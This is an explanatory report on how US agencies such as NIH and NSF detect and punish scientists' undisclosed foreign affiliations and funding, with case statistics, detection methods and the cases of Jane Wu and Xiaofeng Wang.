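Universities have a separate duty to report foreign money to the Education Department. *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities' Foreign Funders* (Quinn, 2026) explains that section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires them to report when a foreign source gives them more than $250,000 in a year through gifts or contracts. If the source is not a government, they have to identify only its country.

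These reports could help agencies check scientists' disclosures. If a university reported a large contract with a Chinese company, for example, an agency could ask which professor did the work. But the reports miss most of what NIH was looking for. They leave out money that a foreign university pays directly to a professor, because the professor's American employer receives none of it, and many research grants are too small to cross the reporting threshold.

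The reports are also hard to check. To find an unreported gift, an outsider would have to compare a university's report with the donor's accounts, but a total for a whole country does not identify the donor. The Education Department began to demand names and addresses about six years ago and told universities that it would keep them confidential. In the summer of 2026 it published the names of 92 foreign entities and said that it would release the rest. AAU sued, and in November a federal judge, Tanya Chutkan, issued a preliminary injunction, writing that section 117 requires only the total from each country. Pro-Israel groups have asked the court to allow the names to be released. The American Council on Education had warned that exposure could put some donors at risk of religious or other persecution.

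The 92 names, the most concrete figure to come out of the dispute in 2026, are funding sources that universities did report, so they do not measure under-reporting. Estimating the unreported money would require a list of payments reported by donors, much like Open Payments.

NSF collects its own foreign financial reports from universities. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026), an article for a project that tracks canceled research grants, reports that NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 over claims that foreign funding had not been sufficiently disclosed. The suspensions rest on allegations, so these 18 grants can't be counted as confirmed errors.

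### Why were entries wrong?

A scientist may leave out a foreign post because the rule was unclear, the university's administrators made a mistake, or the scientist forgot or wanted to hide it. NIH's tables sort cases by what was missing, and neither they nor the inspectors' surveys divide omissions by cause. There is evidence for three of these four causes, but not enough to give any of them a percentage.

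Confusion about the rules is the easiest problem to document. GAO's *Federal Research* (2020) warned that, without agency policies on non-financial conflicts, researchers might not fully understand what to report. HHS OIG's *Most Institutions That Received NIH Funding Did Not Fully Understand When They Must Report* (2025) tested institutions with 12 short scenarios about donations. NIH confirmed that eight described support that institutions must report and four described gifts that they need not. In one of the eight, a donor pledges $1 million a year for a professor's research and asks for written updates. That request makes the money reportable because the donor expects something in return.

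Of 886 institutions, 170 (19 percent) recognized all eight reportable donations and 220 (25 percent) recognized none. Random guessing would get all eight wrong only once in 256 attempts, so the 220 were not guessing but either misunderstood the rule consistently or said they did not know. Among institutions that receive more than $10 million a year from NIH, 10 percent got all eight right, compared with 21 percent of the others. Three-quarters of respondents said a clearer distinction would help them comply, but only 6 percent had asked for or received guidance beyond NIH's website. NIH agreed to clarify the rule, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due on December 9, 2026.

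The inspectors invited 2,403 institutions to take the survey, so the 886 that responded may not be typical. They also tested hypothetical cases instead of real disclosures. Donations are an unusually difficult category, and an administrator who can't tell a gift from a grant may still know that a salaried professorship in Shanghai must be disclosed.

Administrators' mistakes were common too, at least in the first years of enforcement. In the 2022 survey, HHS OIG found that 69 percent of institutions did not require investigators to disclose every type of foreign interest and support that federal rules covered. These included nearly four in five of the smaller institutions and about half of the larger ones. More than a year after NIH's 2019 notice, 44 percent of institutions still did not ask about at least one of three things the notice had specifically mentioned: talent programs, in-kind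 resources and professional affiliations. About one in six asked about none of them.

One of these mistakes could lead an honest scientist to make a false entry. Investigators must disclose any equity, however small, in a company that is not publicly traded. But 191 institutions asked about such equity only above a dollar threshold, apparently borrowed from the rule for publicly traded shares. A scientist with a small stake in a foreign start-up could therefore answer every question on the university's form truthfully without NIH learning of the stake. About 60 percent of institutions complained that federal agencies' requirements were inconsistent, and NSF and NIH did differ on this point.

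Until January 2022, NIH's form for other support did not require the scientist's signature. Before then, either the scientist or the grants office could have caused an omission, and the form alone would not show which. NIH contacted institutions about 158 of its 273 cases in 2018 and 2019, before the signature was required.

There is less evidence on forgetting. People can easily forget small payments like those in the pelvic-mesh study, and some scientists surely forgot a visiting title or a short stay abroad, but few people forget having a laboratory.

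NIH has published detailed examples of concealment but no count of cases. Lauer describes four composites of real cases. One scientist told his American medical school that he gave a few lectures at a foreign university, but he had a six-month contract there, a working laboratory and more than $500,000 a year in support. Another called his talent award "just an honor, nothing more". His school then found a signed contract with a salary of over $100,000, a $75,000 housing allowance and $1 million in start-up funds. A third said he had only lent his name to a former student's grant and had never read it. His school concluded that he had played a major part in writing it and had overseen the work.

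A scientist's response to questions about an omission is better evidence of intent than the omission itself. Someone who forgot or misread a rule will usually correct the entry when an institution raises it. The scientist with the talent award kept denying any foreign work even after his school had found the contract. The one with the former student's grant first denied receiving foreign money, then said he had only lent his name after his school found the applications. Valdez's testimony also lists repeated misrepresentation during inquiries among the problems NIH has encountered. The best available measure of concealment would be the number of the 273 cases in which the scientist denied the tie when first asked. NIH could report that number, but its summaries don't include it.

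The types of omission give a rough indication of how often unclear rules were to blame. Unclear wording does not easily explain the 197 cases of undisclosed grant support, since even the old rules plainly covered money. It could plausibly be the full explanation in 66 cases, about a quarter of the total, after excluding the 10 cases without a violation. The 197 omissions were not necessarily deliberate, since some of those scientists may have had careless administrators or believed that a grant held by a foreign university was not theirs to report. Still, confusion over the rules was probably not the main cause among the cases NIH pursued. It may well have been the main cause among the many scientists NIH never examined, whose omissions were probably smaller.

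### How often was research harmed?

Some of the harms officials feared in 2018 did occur, according to Lauer. NIH funded duplicate projects and projects whose leaders had committed time elsewhere, and one reviewer sent confidential applications to scientists in China after promising in writing not to share them. Nobody took steps to keep some financial conflicts from biasing the research.

The examples range from clear losses to risks. In one composite case, a scientist had an NIH proposal translated and won a foreign grant for the same work, and the medical school later refunded more than $1 million. In another, a scientist owned most of a foreign company, valued at $20 million, that sold products derived from his NIH-funded research. That is a serious conflict of interest, but Lauer does not say any results were biased.

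NSF has published four case studies with a similar mix. A professor's company took federal money for research the professor had already done at a foreign institution. Another investigator held a foreign appointment while on extended leave, supposedly to visit family, and the university returned the money it had received since the leave began. A third shared reviewers' names and scores from a scientific association's peer review and pressed a co-author to submit a paper the co-author thought might be wrong. In the fourth case, the researcher left the country without fully answering a subpoena, and NSF describes no damage to the research itself.

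Agencies choose case studies that are striking, so theSELECTED cases can't show how common harm was. Valdez told Congress that some of the undisclosed foreign support overlapped with NIH-funded work, but gave no number. NIH's breakdown of violations has no category for duplicate funding or leaked applications. The government secured repayments in 55 of the contacted cases, but these are a poor proxy for financial loss, because an institution may pay to settle a dispute and a leaked application has no obvious price.

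Defenders of the enforcement can fairly reply that an omission does harm even if the research is sound, because the agency chose among applicants without knowing what one of them had hidden. Lauer wrote that if NIH had known about one Ohio State University scientist's foreign positions and equity, it would have refused the grants or acted to protect them. Because grant money is limited, another applicant may have lost out. But the argument is much weaker for an unpaid title or a small stake in a company, and the 236 serious violations did not necessarily damage 236 projects.

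Universities may hold better information. In the 2022 survey, 88 percent of institutions told HHS OIG they could examine whether undisclosed support had affected the integrity of the research, and 89 percent said they could review a project for bias after discovering an undisclosed financial interest. The inspectors did not ask what any such reviews had found.

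## How were undeclared ties found?

About half of the cases NIH pursued began with its own staff, who compared grant files with published papers. Scientists' employers reported nearly a third, and the FBI referred the rest. NIH staff could check the employers and funders that papers often name, while universities could search their employees' email and the FBI could use subpoenas and intelligence. NSF now routinely compares disclosures with papers and patents, but this can't reveal a private contract or a foreign bank account.

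### Where NIH's cases came from

Valdez and colleagues divide the 273 contacted cases by the original source of the concern. Cases that came from institutions are called institutional self-disclosures, meaning that the employer reported the concern, though the scientist may not have.

| Source | NIH contacted the institution in 2018–2019 | 2020 to June 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 96 | 39 | 135 |
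| Institutions | 20 | 65 | 85 |
| FBI | 42 | 11 | 53 |
| All | 158 | 115 | 273 |

Institutions brought 13 percent of the cases in the first period and 57 percent in the second. Their share grew because NIH staff and the FBI brought far fewer cases each year. Counting from July 2018, when NIH began contacting institutions, the first period lasted about 18 months, and the second lasted nearly six and a half years. Between the two periods, NIH staff went from 64 cases a year to six, and the FBI from 28 to fewer than two. Institutions went from about 13 cases a year to 10, so their larger share doesn't show that universities had become much better at policing themselves.

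The decline in new cases is harder to explain. In 2018 NIH staff had a backlog of old papers going back years, which they could clear only once. Many scientists presumably corrected their forms after NIH's warnings, and some may have given up foreign posts or stopped mentioning them in print. Each of these would reduce the number of new cases. The decline has continued. Since the 2024 edition of the summary by Valdez and colleagues, NIH staff have added five cases, institutions four and the FBI one.

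The labels for how cases were found are also not fully reliable. In 2021 Lauer attributed 75 of 214 cases to law enforcement, 56 to institutions and 83 to other routes, such as anonymous tips and NIH staff. Five years later the total had risen to 273, but NIH attributed only 53 cases to the FBI. Some of the 75 may have come from other police agencies, or NIH may have relabeled them. A case can involve both an FBI referral and a suspicious paper, and someone then has to choose which to record as the source.

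### From a published paper to a contract

Scientists usually list their employers at the top of a paper and thank their funders at the end. A grant missing from an NIH form may appear, sometimes with its number, in a journal that NIH staff can read. In Senate testimony, Lauer said NIH had trained staff to spot and report suspicious activity by key scientists and peer reviewers.

Publications usually provided only a lead to an undeclared tie. In one of Lauer's composite cases, a scientist had cited his foreign grants in several publications, but said he had merely lent his name to a former student's grant. His medical school at first passed his denial on to NIH, and found the grant applications only after NIH pushed back.

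A case from the University of Florida shows how much more an employer can find. In January 2019 NIH wrote to the university about a chemistry professor who might have hidden foreign posts and funding. The university secured his email and other electronic files, then searched them along with public websites. It did not interview him, his supervisors or his associates. The review is in the Florida House of Representatives' *Meeting Packet* (2020), a collection of documents for a state inquiry into research institutions.

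The professor had told NIH that he was an adjunct distinguished professor at a Chinese university. The review found that he was also its vice president, that he directed an institute at a second Chinese university, and that he recruited American researchers for Chinese talent programs. Progress reports in his email listed four Chinese grants. He had cited the same grants in recent papers, so NIH could in principle have found them without his email. The university could not confirm that he had received the Chinese grant named in NIH's letter, but following up on the letter revealed a much larger set of omissions.

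Many employers seem to have known little about undeclared ties before NIH wrote to them. Lauer (2020), in *Protecting US Biomedical Science Integrity From Undue Foreign Interference*, quoted a letter in which an institution told one of its scientists that it had been unaware of his extra funding until NIH contacted it.

### Moffitt Cancer Center investigates itself

The best-documented case of an institution disclosing undeclared ties itself is Moffitt Cancer Center in Tampa, Florida. Moffitt had had an official partnership with a cancer hospital in Tianjin since 2008. Under a 2014 agreement, the hospital paid Moffitt $500,000 a year. Moffitt knew about the partnership but not about most of the personal arrangements that developed around it. It began its review after NIH sent a general warning to grant recipients.

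The documents in the Florida packet show how slowly the facts emerged. In October 2018 Moffitt's compliance office reminded faculty that their disclosures had to be accurate. The next month, four senior people opened bank accounts in Tianjin to receive talent-program money. In January 2019 one of them told compliance staff that he belonged to the Thousand Talents Program. (Moffitt's summary of the investigation says he also mentioned the bank account. Its chronology says he didn't.)

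In April the compliance office learned that a full-time employee was working from China. It later commissioned a review of media coverage of him, and the results led it to order a similar review for his supervisor, Howard McLeod. In August the center's director, Thomas Sellers, disclosed his own participation after attending a compliance seminar, according to the summary. A search of staff email in September found talent-program applications for Sellers, chief executive Alan List, and a third leader. Formal interviews followed in November, and Moffitt reported its findings to NIH on December 12, eleven months after the first admission.

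Moffitt counted at least six talent program participants. Publication matching would probably have identified McLeod, who had co-authored papers that listed a Chinese university as his only employer. He had also told Moffitt every year that he was in a talent program, but he never said how much money came with it. The summary mentions no such papers for the other five, whose arrangements were discovered through conversations, applications and email.

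Even email was incomplete evidence, because Sheng Wei, who had recruited most of the others, often wrote in Mandarin to web-based addresses that investigators could not trace to a person or organization. Several leaders had also recorded application videos in which they promised to work two or three months a year on the program. Wei told investigators that these promises were a lie applicants had to tell to get the money. If he was right, the applications were good evidence of undisclosed payments but not of how much time the leaders spent on the program.

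An institution that investigates itself also has to decide what to tell its leaders. Moffitt's lawyers briefed List on the informal findings on September 17, nearly two weeks before they met him about his own application. Several participants said they had joined partly because List had. An outside agency would not have had to decide what to tell Moffitt's leaders, but it would have needed legal authority to read the email.

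Moffitt found no evidence of stolen intellectual property or harm to research or patients. Sellers's lawyer called Moffitt's account "Nonsense" and was preparing a defamation suit, according to Ong's *Report describes offshore accounts held by Moffitt scientists*. The Hospitalist reported that prosecutors had not charged any of the former employees.

Universities also have a selfish reason to report a hidden contract that their research office finds, even if doing so means losing a valued professor. Agencies can penalize a university that knew of an omission and did nothing.

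### Why did so many FBI cases involve talent programs?

NIH also breaks down the violations by source. Its percentages are easy to misread because they are all shares of the full 273 cases. Undisclosed talent awards look equally common in the staff cases (18.3 percent) and the FBI cases (17.9 percent), but the rates differ greatly when calculated from each source's own cases.

| What the scientist had not disclosed | NIH staff (135 cases) | Institutions (85) | FBI (53) |
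|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign affiliation | 112 (83%) | 75 (88%) | 51 (96%) |
| Grant support | 98 (73%) | 58 (68%) | 41 (77%) |
| Talent award | 50 (37%) | 41 (48%) | 49 (92%) |
| Equity, patent or other significant financial interest | 21 (16%) | 23 (27%) | 10 (19%) |
| Any serious violation | 110 (81%) | 75 (88%) | 51 (96%) |

The sources differ little on grants but greatly on talent awards, possibly because they had access to different information. Scientists have reasons to thank a funder in print but no reason to publish an employment contract, so NIH staff could find the grant and miss the contract. The FBI had other ways to learn about contracts.

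The other explanation is that the FBI went looking for talent-program members. If agents start from a list of recruits, nearly all their cases will involve a talent award, no matter how common such awards are among scientists with hidden ties. Such lists existed. One of Lauer's 2020 slides quotes a passage saying that official Chinese websites named more than 300 US government researchers and more than 600 corporate employees who had accepted Thousand Talents money. All 53 FBI cases also concerned China, compared with 120 of the 135 staff cases and 70 of the 85 institutional ones, which suggests the FBI had a narrower target.

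The FBI's choice of cases probably explains more of the gap. NIH's table records what was known about each case by the time it reported, including anything the university found after NIH wrote to it. If universities searched email thoroughly, they should have found any talent contracts in the NIH staff's cases too. Institutions that started the inquiry themselves had access to email from the beginning, and they found talent awards in 48 percent of cases, much closer to the NIH staff's 37 percent than to the FBI's 92 percent.

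That argument assumes that universities searched thoroughly, and some surely did not. NIH could test this assumption by publishing how many of the 50 talent awards in the staff cases were discovered only after it contacted the university. Until it does, it would be a mistake to treat the 92 percent as the share of scientists with hidden Chinese ties who belong to talent programs, or the 37 percent as evidence that most do not.

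### How NSF compares disclosures with papers and patents

NSF searches for undisclosed ties without waiting for a tip. In guidelines published in 2023, it assigns this search to one office, under its chief of research security. The program officers who manage grants may report something suspicious that they come across in their normal work, but they may not go looking for it or use security concerns as a deciding factor when they judge a proposal's merit.

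The office compares scientists' disclosures with Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial indexes of scientific papers, and with the US Patent and Trademark Office's database. It looks mainly for three mismatches:

- A paper lists an employer that the author did not disclose in the proposal.
- A paper thanks a funder that is missing from the author's current and pending support.
- The patent database shows a filing that the scientist left out of annual reports to NSF.

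Before any of this means anything, the office has to establish that the author or inventor is the same person as the grant applicant. The guidelines list five combinations that should match in both sets of records, apparently as alternatives:

- first name and email address
- last name and email address
- first and last name, plus either department or institution
- email address and department
- a persistent identifier, such as an ORCID number

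Two names count as a match even if their middle names differ or they share only part of a hyphenated surname. An ORCID number should belong to only one person, so a shared one is strong evidence. A matching name and institution are much weaker evidence, because a large university may employ several people with the same name.

At this stage NSF calls the match a potential inconsistency. A person must check it before anyone reports the scientist or takes action. If a question remains, the office may write to the university's sponsored research office, which handles grant applications, and ask for an answer within 30 days. The office must explain in the letter that NSF is only verifying information and that the university should take no action beyond supplying it. NSF does not contact the scientist, though it encourages the university to report any unresolved disagreement with the scientist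 over the facts.

If the university or NSF's inspector general confirms the mismatch, it becomes a verified inconsistency. The office can then involve NSF's lawyers, its grants division, the inspector general or other agencies. NSF's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021), the legal notice that created the system, lists the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency as possible recipients of the information. NSF shares personal information this way only about senior personnel.

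NSF's guidelines forbid searches designed to pick out people of a particular national origin or race, including searches by nationality, citizenship or names common in one country. Staff may not, for example, select everyone with a French doctorate or look for co-authors with common Israeli names. But they may search all awards from one year for papers written with institutions in China or another country of concern, so scientists who work with colleagues in China will still come up more often.

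Universities had objected to the system before NSF published these rules. COGR pointed out in its *Comments in Response to National Science Foundation Notice* (2021) that scientists would have to answer for errors in commercial databases they did not control. Scientists could ask to see their records, but NSF's rules allowed 20 days for access and up to 30 for corrections, and scientists had to pay for access. COGR also worried that NSF would compare old forms with newer disclosure rules, and asked it to look back no further than 2021.

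COGR proposed letting scientists run the check on themselves before they applied, so that they could correct a forgotten title before it became an inconsistency. A dishonest applicant could also use the check to learn which ties NSF couldn't see. That risk seems acceptable if most omissions are mistakes, since the databases are public or commercially available and a determined person can search them anyway. The 2023 guidelines included the procedural rules COGR had asked for but not a self-check.

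### One invented researcher

Suppose Wei Zhang is a professor of mechanical engineering at a large American university. She has an NSF grant and has disclosed no foreign posts or funding. NSF's comparison produces three potential inconsistencies: a paper with her ORCID number lists a visiting post in Hangzhou, another of her papers acknowledges China's main science foundation, and a patent assigned to her university names Wei Zhang as an inventor but does not appear in her annual reports.

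The patent is a false match. The inventor is a chemist with the same name at the same university, and the computer accepted the match because first name, last name and institution all agreed. An NSF analyst notices that the patent covers a drug ingredient, finds two Wei Zhangs in the staff directory and drops the item. If the patent had covered a heat-resistant coating, the analyst might have had to ask the university which Wei Zhang was the inventor.

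NSF does ask about the other two items. The research office speaks to Zhang and learns that the Chinese grant belongs to a co-author. Acknowledgments often list the funders of everyone who worked on a paper, so the database correctly linked the grant to the paper, but Zhang did not have to disclose it. The visiting post is real, current and unpaid. She should have listed it on her biographical sketch, and the university confirms the omission.

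Suppose the university in Hangzhou also pays her $40,000 a year through a separate consulting contract, into a Chinese bank account. No paper or patent mentions the money, so NSF has found her unpaid title but not the payments. The research office has answered both of NSF's questions correctly and may see no reason to read her email.

### Which agencies check everyone?

GAO found that the Defense Department and NSF routinely check proposals for undeclared ties, while NIH and NASA check only when they suspect a problem or when a university, a whistleblower or the police report one. The Energy Department assesses the risk of each funding call, then reviews proposals before selection and throughout the life of the project.

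Checking only when suspicion arises takes fewer resources and bothers fewer innocent people. But it tends to find ties that someone happens to notice, and a scientist with discreet colleagues and few foreign papers may never attract attention. Routine checks treat applicants more equally but produce more false leads, which someone has to resolve. NASA may struggle to do even the more limited kind of review, since it abolished the office responsible in April 2025 and had not confirmed a replacement when GAO examined the agency.

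NIH and NASA do screen small companies in advance when they apply for research funding. A 2022 law requires agencies to assess security risks in the federal programs that fund research at these companies. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2026) found that all 11 agencies or components it reviewed, including NIH and NASA, used several sources of information to screen companies. The Air Force, the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency also cited classified or counterintelligence sources in their plans. NIH therefore checks a company applying for a small-business award in ways it does not routinely check a professor applying for an ordinary research grant, even though the professor's grant may be larger.

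NSF is testing a more intensive review called TRUST, starting with proposals in quantum research. Analysts flag possible concerns and may ask the university for more information. A team of five or six people from across NSF then decides whether the project needs safeguards. NSF plans to extend the review to other fields, including artificial intelligence.

### What automated matching gets wrong

Companies now sell this kind of screening. Dimensions advertises a service that uses publications and funding acknowledgments to identify dual affiliations and links to foreign talent programs. After the Defense Department, now also known as the Department of War, ordered an audit, Exiger's *Interactive research security landscape* mapped 92,301 publications involving 30 universities. Agencies can use such products to search on a very large scale, but the results don't show how many of the flagged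 ties are real or how many scientists failed to disclose them.

Funding data are incomplete. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) found in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* that the share of new papers in Web of Science with any funding information rose from 5 percent in 2005 to just over half in 2021. Some of the other papers had no funding to report, but anyone searching these data for undisclosed grants will find nothing about any of them.

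The same funder can also appear under dozens of names. Dalsgaard and his co-authors collected 7.4 million different spellings and descriptions of funders and matched 1.9 million of them to known organizations. The matched names accounted for 72 percent of all mentions because common names were easy to match. Only 0.1 percent of names that appeared at least 1,000 times went unmatched, compared with 74 percent of names that appeared fewer than about ten times. A grant from China's national science foundation should therefore be easy to spot, while one from a small city's talent fund could be missed. The team also tried language models in early experiments, but the models tended to confuse similar organizations or give confident but wrong judgments about matches.

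Errors in affiliation data can lead to false accusations as well as missed ties. OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, assigns authors to institutions automatically. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that its staff compared the index with major security watch lists and removed 6,191 false links to 192 listed organizations. Companies and small institutes with short names were especially prone to these errors. In *bad data quality for affiliations*, a discussion on an OpenAlex forum, one researcher wrote in 2025 that the index had placed them at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, a country they had never visited. Jahn's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* showed that the index also has records that name the author but not the institution, which a search for foreign posts would miss. OpenAlex is not among the databases in NSF's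 guidelines, so these errors illustrate a general problem and do not measure NSF's own accuracy.

A correct record of an affiliation can still mislead. A paper may appear a year or more after the work, and the author may have left the listed post by then. Some scientists keep a courtesy title from a former employer, and a co-author may add an affiliation out of politeness. When NIH asked about undisclosed posts, some scientists replied that the affiliations in their papers were "in error". Lauer listed this reply among denials that documents contradicted, but it could be true in another case. Settling the question takes evidence beyond the paper, such as a contract, a salary record or proof of time spent abroad. Publication delays can also hide a new post, which may not appear in print until after the agency has awarded the grant.

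Matching records may not reveal the best-hidden ties. In testimony to Congress, HHS (2024) described foreign payments of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars that scientists received in cash or directly into their personal bank accounts. Asking the foreign employer may not help either. Some foreign institutions sent American universities "comfort letters" containing demonstrably false information, which a university could pass on in good faith while doing what NIH asked.

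## What happened to researchers who were never charged?

Nearly half of the scientists whose cases NIH raised with their employers resigned or lost their jobs, although only three cases ended in a criminal conviction. The university usually imposed the penalty, after a confidential inquiry in which it answered to NIH on the scientist's behalf. Agencies have since published rules for matching their response to the risk, but there is little evidence that these rules have made disclosures more accurate.

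### From a letter to a lost grant

NIH's Office of Extramural Research, which manages grants to outside institutions, closes most allegations internally. If it writes to anyone about an allegation, it writes to the scientist's institution. *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023) reports that some 100 institutions began to receive such emails in late 2018, asking them to investigate one or more of their faculty. NIH says it can also remove the scientist as a peer reviewer after an initial assessment, so a scientist can lose that role before the institution finishes its inquiry.

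The institution then investigates, and may search email, compare contracts with grant files and ask the scientist for a written account. It reports back to NIH, sometimes with a remedy, such as a new lead investigator or a refund. GAO found that if NIH still wants to act against the grant, a group of senior officials and a government lawyer must first review the decision. The institution can appeal to a board in NIH's parent department if NIH ends the grant unilaterally, but has nothing to appeal if it agreed to end the grant.

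### Results of the 273 cases

Valdez and colleagues report these outcomes as of June 2026. The percentages here use each source's own cases as the base.

| Outcome for the scientist | All (273) | Found by NIH staff (135) | Reported by institutions (85) | Referred by FBI (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned or dismissed | 122 (45%) | 47 (35%) | 46 (54%) | 29 (55%) |
| Barred from NIH grants by the institution | 57 (21%) | 37 (27%) | 13 (15%) | 7 (13%) |
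| Removed from peer review | 214 (78%) | 98 (73%) | 71 (84%) | 45 (85%) |

The first two rows add up to 179 scientists, or 66 percent, who lost their place on NIH grants. NIH had found serious violations by 236 scientists, so at least 57 of them had kept their place, though some of their reviews may still be open.

NIH counts dismissals and resignations together. A professor who quit just before being fired is counted the same as one who left for a better job during the inquiry. NIH also doesn't break down outcomes by type of violation, so readers can't check whether scientists who hid a laboratory fared worse than those who hid a small grant.

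Scientists whose own institutions reported them left their jobs more often than those NIH staff found. Some employers probably reported a case only after deciding to part with the scientist. Talent contracts don't explain the pattern very well, because they were nearly twice as common in the FBI's cases as in the institutions' cases, yet scientists in the two groups left their jobs at almost the same rate.

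The early cases involved established researchers. *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* (Mervis, 2020) reports that NIH had investigated 189 scientists by June 2020, when it presented its first detailed figures. About three-quarters of them had active NIH grants, with 285 grants worth $164 million in total. Slightly more than half had reviewed applications for NIH in the previous two years.

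At that point 54 scientists had left their jobs and institutions had barred 77 from applying for NIH grants. Six years later the number of departures had more than doubled, while the number barred had fallen to 57. Some of the 77 probably left later, and others may have regained the right to apply. A medical researcher who cannot apply for grants may soon lose their laboratory, and could eventually lose their job as well.

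The 2025 edition of NIH's summary listed 237 scientists with serious violations and eight with none. The 2026 edition covers two more cases but lists 236 with serious violations and ten with none, so NIH must have withdrawn at least one finding. NIH doesn't say whether anyone got a job or a grant back as a result.

### Who paid the money back?

The government received or was promised repayments in 55 cases, for a total of $39.6 million. Justice Department actions settled six of these cases for $17.7 million, an average of about $2.9 million. NIH secured the other $21.9 million through administrative channels in 49 cases, an average of roughly $450,000.

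The six are presumably the three convictions and three civil settlements that Valdez and colleagues list. The settlements were with institutions, not individual scientists, under the False Claims Act. Van Andel Research Institute, a biomedical center in Michigan, settled twice. Cleveland Clinic agreed to pay more than $7 million, about two-fifths of the Justice Department's total, over allegations of undisclosed foreign funding.

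Pursuing the institution makes sense because it received the money. But this gives universities a strong financial reason to show that they have acted against the scientist, and a defense that later proves wrong could be expensive.

NSF used similar powers on a smaller scale. Between 2019 and October 2023 it suspended 24 grants and terminated 16 others after investigations of foreign affiliations, according to The Daily Northwestern, which took the figures from *Science*.

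### Could a scientist contest the accusation?

On paper, researchers can respond and appeal. GAO found that NIH, NSF and NASA have written procedures for both, and for notifying institutions and their key researchers. NIH officials told GAO that a scientist could appeal without going through the institution, but that no one had done so. Scientists have further rights if an agency refers them for suspension or debarment, which would cut them off from federal awards.

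Nobody appealed, but 122 people left their jobs, so it is hard to believe that everyone was satisfied. Some may not have known they could appeal. For many others, an appeal to NIH would not have addressed the decision that ended their employment, because the university had made it.

Universities are poorly placed to defend their scientists. NSF historically relied on institutions to vet the people it funded (Smith and Pilz, 2022, *Protecting Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the U.S. Government's Crackdown*). A university may therefore have to explain why its own checks failed while it investigates the professor and protects its other grants. People GAO interviewed said institutions might put their relationship with an agency ahead of defending a researcher. One said universities' internal appeals typically lack due process, partly because scientists don't receive enough information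 to dispute the agency's accusations. GAO did not measure how often this happens.

NIH replies that privacy requires it to keep cases confidential and that institutions decide whom to employ. Institutions do have that legal authority, but NIH can leave them with few options. If NIH will no longer accept a researcher as lead investigator, a medical school that expects its faculty to bring in grants has much less reason to keep that person. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold evidence from the person accused, though it is a good reason not to publish names.

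NIH already gives some applicants more information. Under rules that followed an April 2026 law, its parent department must tell small companies when they lose an award because of a security risk, and which category of risk it was (NIH, 2026). NIH could give professors the same information without making anything public. NASA will not suspend or terminate an award over foreign influence until the recipient has exhausted its appeals, including any in court.

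In December 2020, GAO recommended that the Defense and Energy Departments adopt written procedures for handling suspected violations, but the departments had not finalized them by August 2025.

### Jane Wu

Jane Wu was a neuroscientist at Northwestern University's medical school. Much of the public information about her case comes from a lawsuit her family brought against the university, which denies the allegations.

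Wu had lived in the United States since 1986 and had been a citizen since 2000. By 2010 she was collaborating with a biophysics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. John Kessler, a former chair of her department, said the dean's office had called the partnership "fine" at the time (Tong, 2025, *NIH probe and lab closure preceded Northwestern University professor's death, lawsuit says*). In January 2019, when she was part of six NIH grants, the university told her that NIH had asked about her. Her former lawyer said the government wanted to know whether she had properly disclosed certain affiliations with China. He said he didn't think she had done anything wrong.

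In its *Complaint* (2025), the Estate of Dr. Jane Wu describes what followed. Two deans summoned Wu at a few hours' notice and asked for a written account of her activities in China. A year later she agreed to a search of her computers and email. In October 2020 the university stopped her from applying for grants and began to reassign the ones she had. Kessler and another colleague took over two of them. In July 2023 the university's lawyer told her that NIH had asked the university either to name a new lead investigator on one remaining grant or to agree to terminate it, and that the university had chosen to terminate it.

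NIH ended its review of Wu by December 2023. Feng (2026) reports in *Family sues after researcher's death, alleging university's probe led to suicide* that NIH cleared her, though the agency declined to comment on its investigation. But in a letter quoted in the complaint, the dean told Wu that there would be "no exoneration letter forthcoming from NIH" and that she would need training before she could apply for grants. The dean also announced a 10 percent pay cut every year until she was funded again, down to a base of $90,000.

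In May 2024 Wu's department chair forwarded a message from Lauer, who wrote that NIH understood Wu to be in good standing at Northwestern and "therefore eligible" to work on its projects. So NIH was relying on the university's view of her standing, while the university had cited the lack of an exoneration from NIH. No public document contains a finding that she could have contested or used to clear her name.

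Later that month the medical school told Wu that it would close her laboratory. She had been preparing an application due on June 5. Feng reports that Northwestern accused her of barricading herself in the laboratory. On May 23 police removed her from her office. She spent two weeks in a psychiatric unit and left the day after the deadline. She died by suicide on July 10, 2024, at 60.

Her family's suit alleges discrimination based on national origin, sex and disability, and argues that the university's actions were a substantial factor in her death. Northwestern told Feng that it "vehemently denies" the allegations. The department chair denied announcing the laboratory's closure or having anything to do with her admission to hospital. Kessler called the closure "somewhat cruel", but said that laboratory space was in high demand and that it was unclear whether anyone had meant to be cruel.

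More than 1,000 academics signed a letter in February 2026 calling on Northwestern to apologize. Around the start of March, a judge allowed the family's lawsuit to proceed, the student journalists Ogburn and Wu reported. On July 16, the judge rejected the university's motion to dismiss on eight of nine counts, including national-origin discrimination, false imprisonment and medical malpractice, according to *Judge Largely Denies Northwestern's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) by the Asian American Scholar Forum, which supports the family. The ruling allows the family to seek evidence from Northwestern but does not settle whether the allegations are true. A hearing is set for August 27.

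### Xiaofeng Wang

Northwestern closed the laboratory more than five years after the first meeting. Indiana University dismissed Xiaofeng Wang, a tenured computer scientist specializing in cybersecurity, within about four months of its first questions.

In December 2024 the university asked Wang about a Chinese grant from 2017–18 that mentioned him and that he had not disclosed to the university, according to a close collaborator's document described in the Indiana Daily Student's *The FBI searched her homes a year ago* (2026). In early March 2025 he told the university that he had accepted a post in Singapore. On March 24 it dismissed his wife, Nianli Ma, a programmer at its libraries. Four days later the FBI searched the couple's two homes, and the provost dismissed Wang by email the same day.

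The university gave no public explanation at the time. The South China Morning Post's *US cyber expert Wang Xiaofeng took Singapore job before FBI raids* reports that staff protested against the university's decision to "summarily terminate" a tenured professor. Search warrants unsealed by a court in October 2025 cited suspected false statements, wire fraud, and theft or bribery involving a federally funded program. To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, which requires more than rumor but much less than proof.

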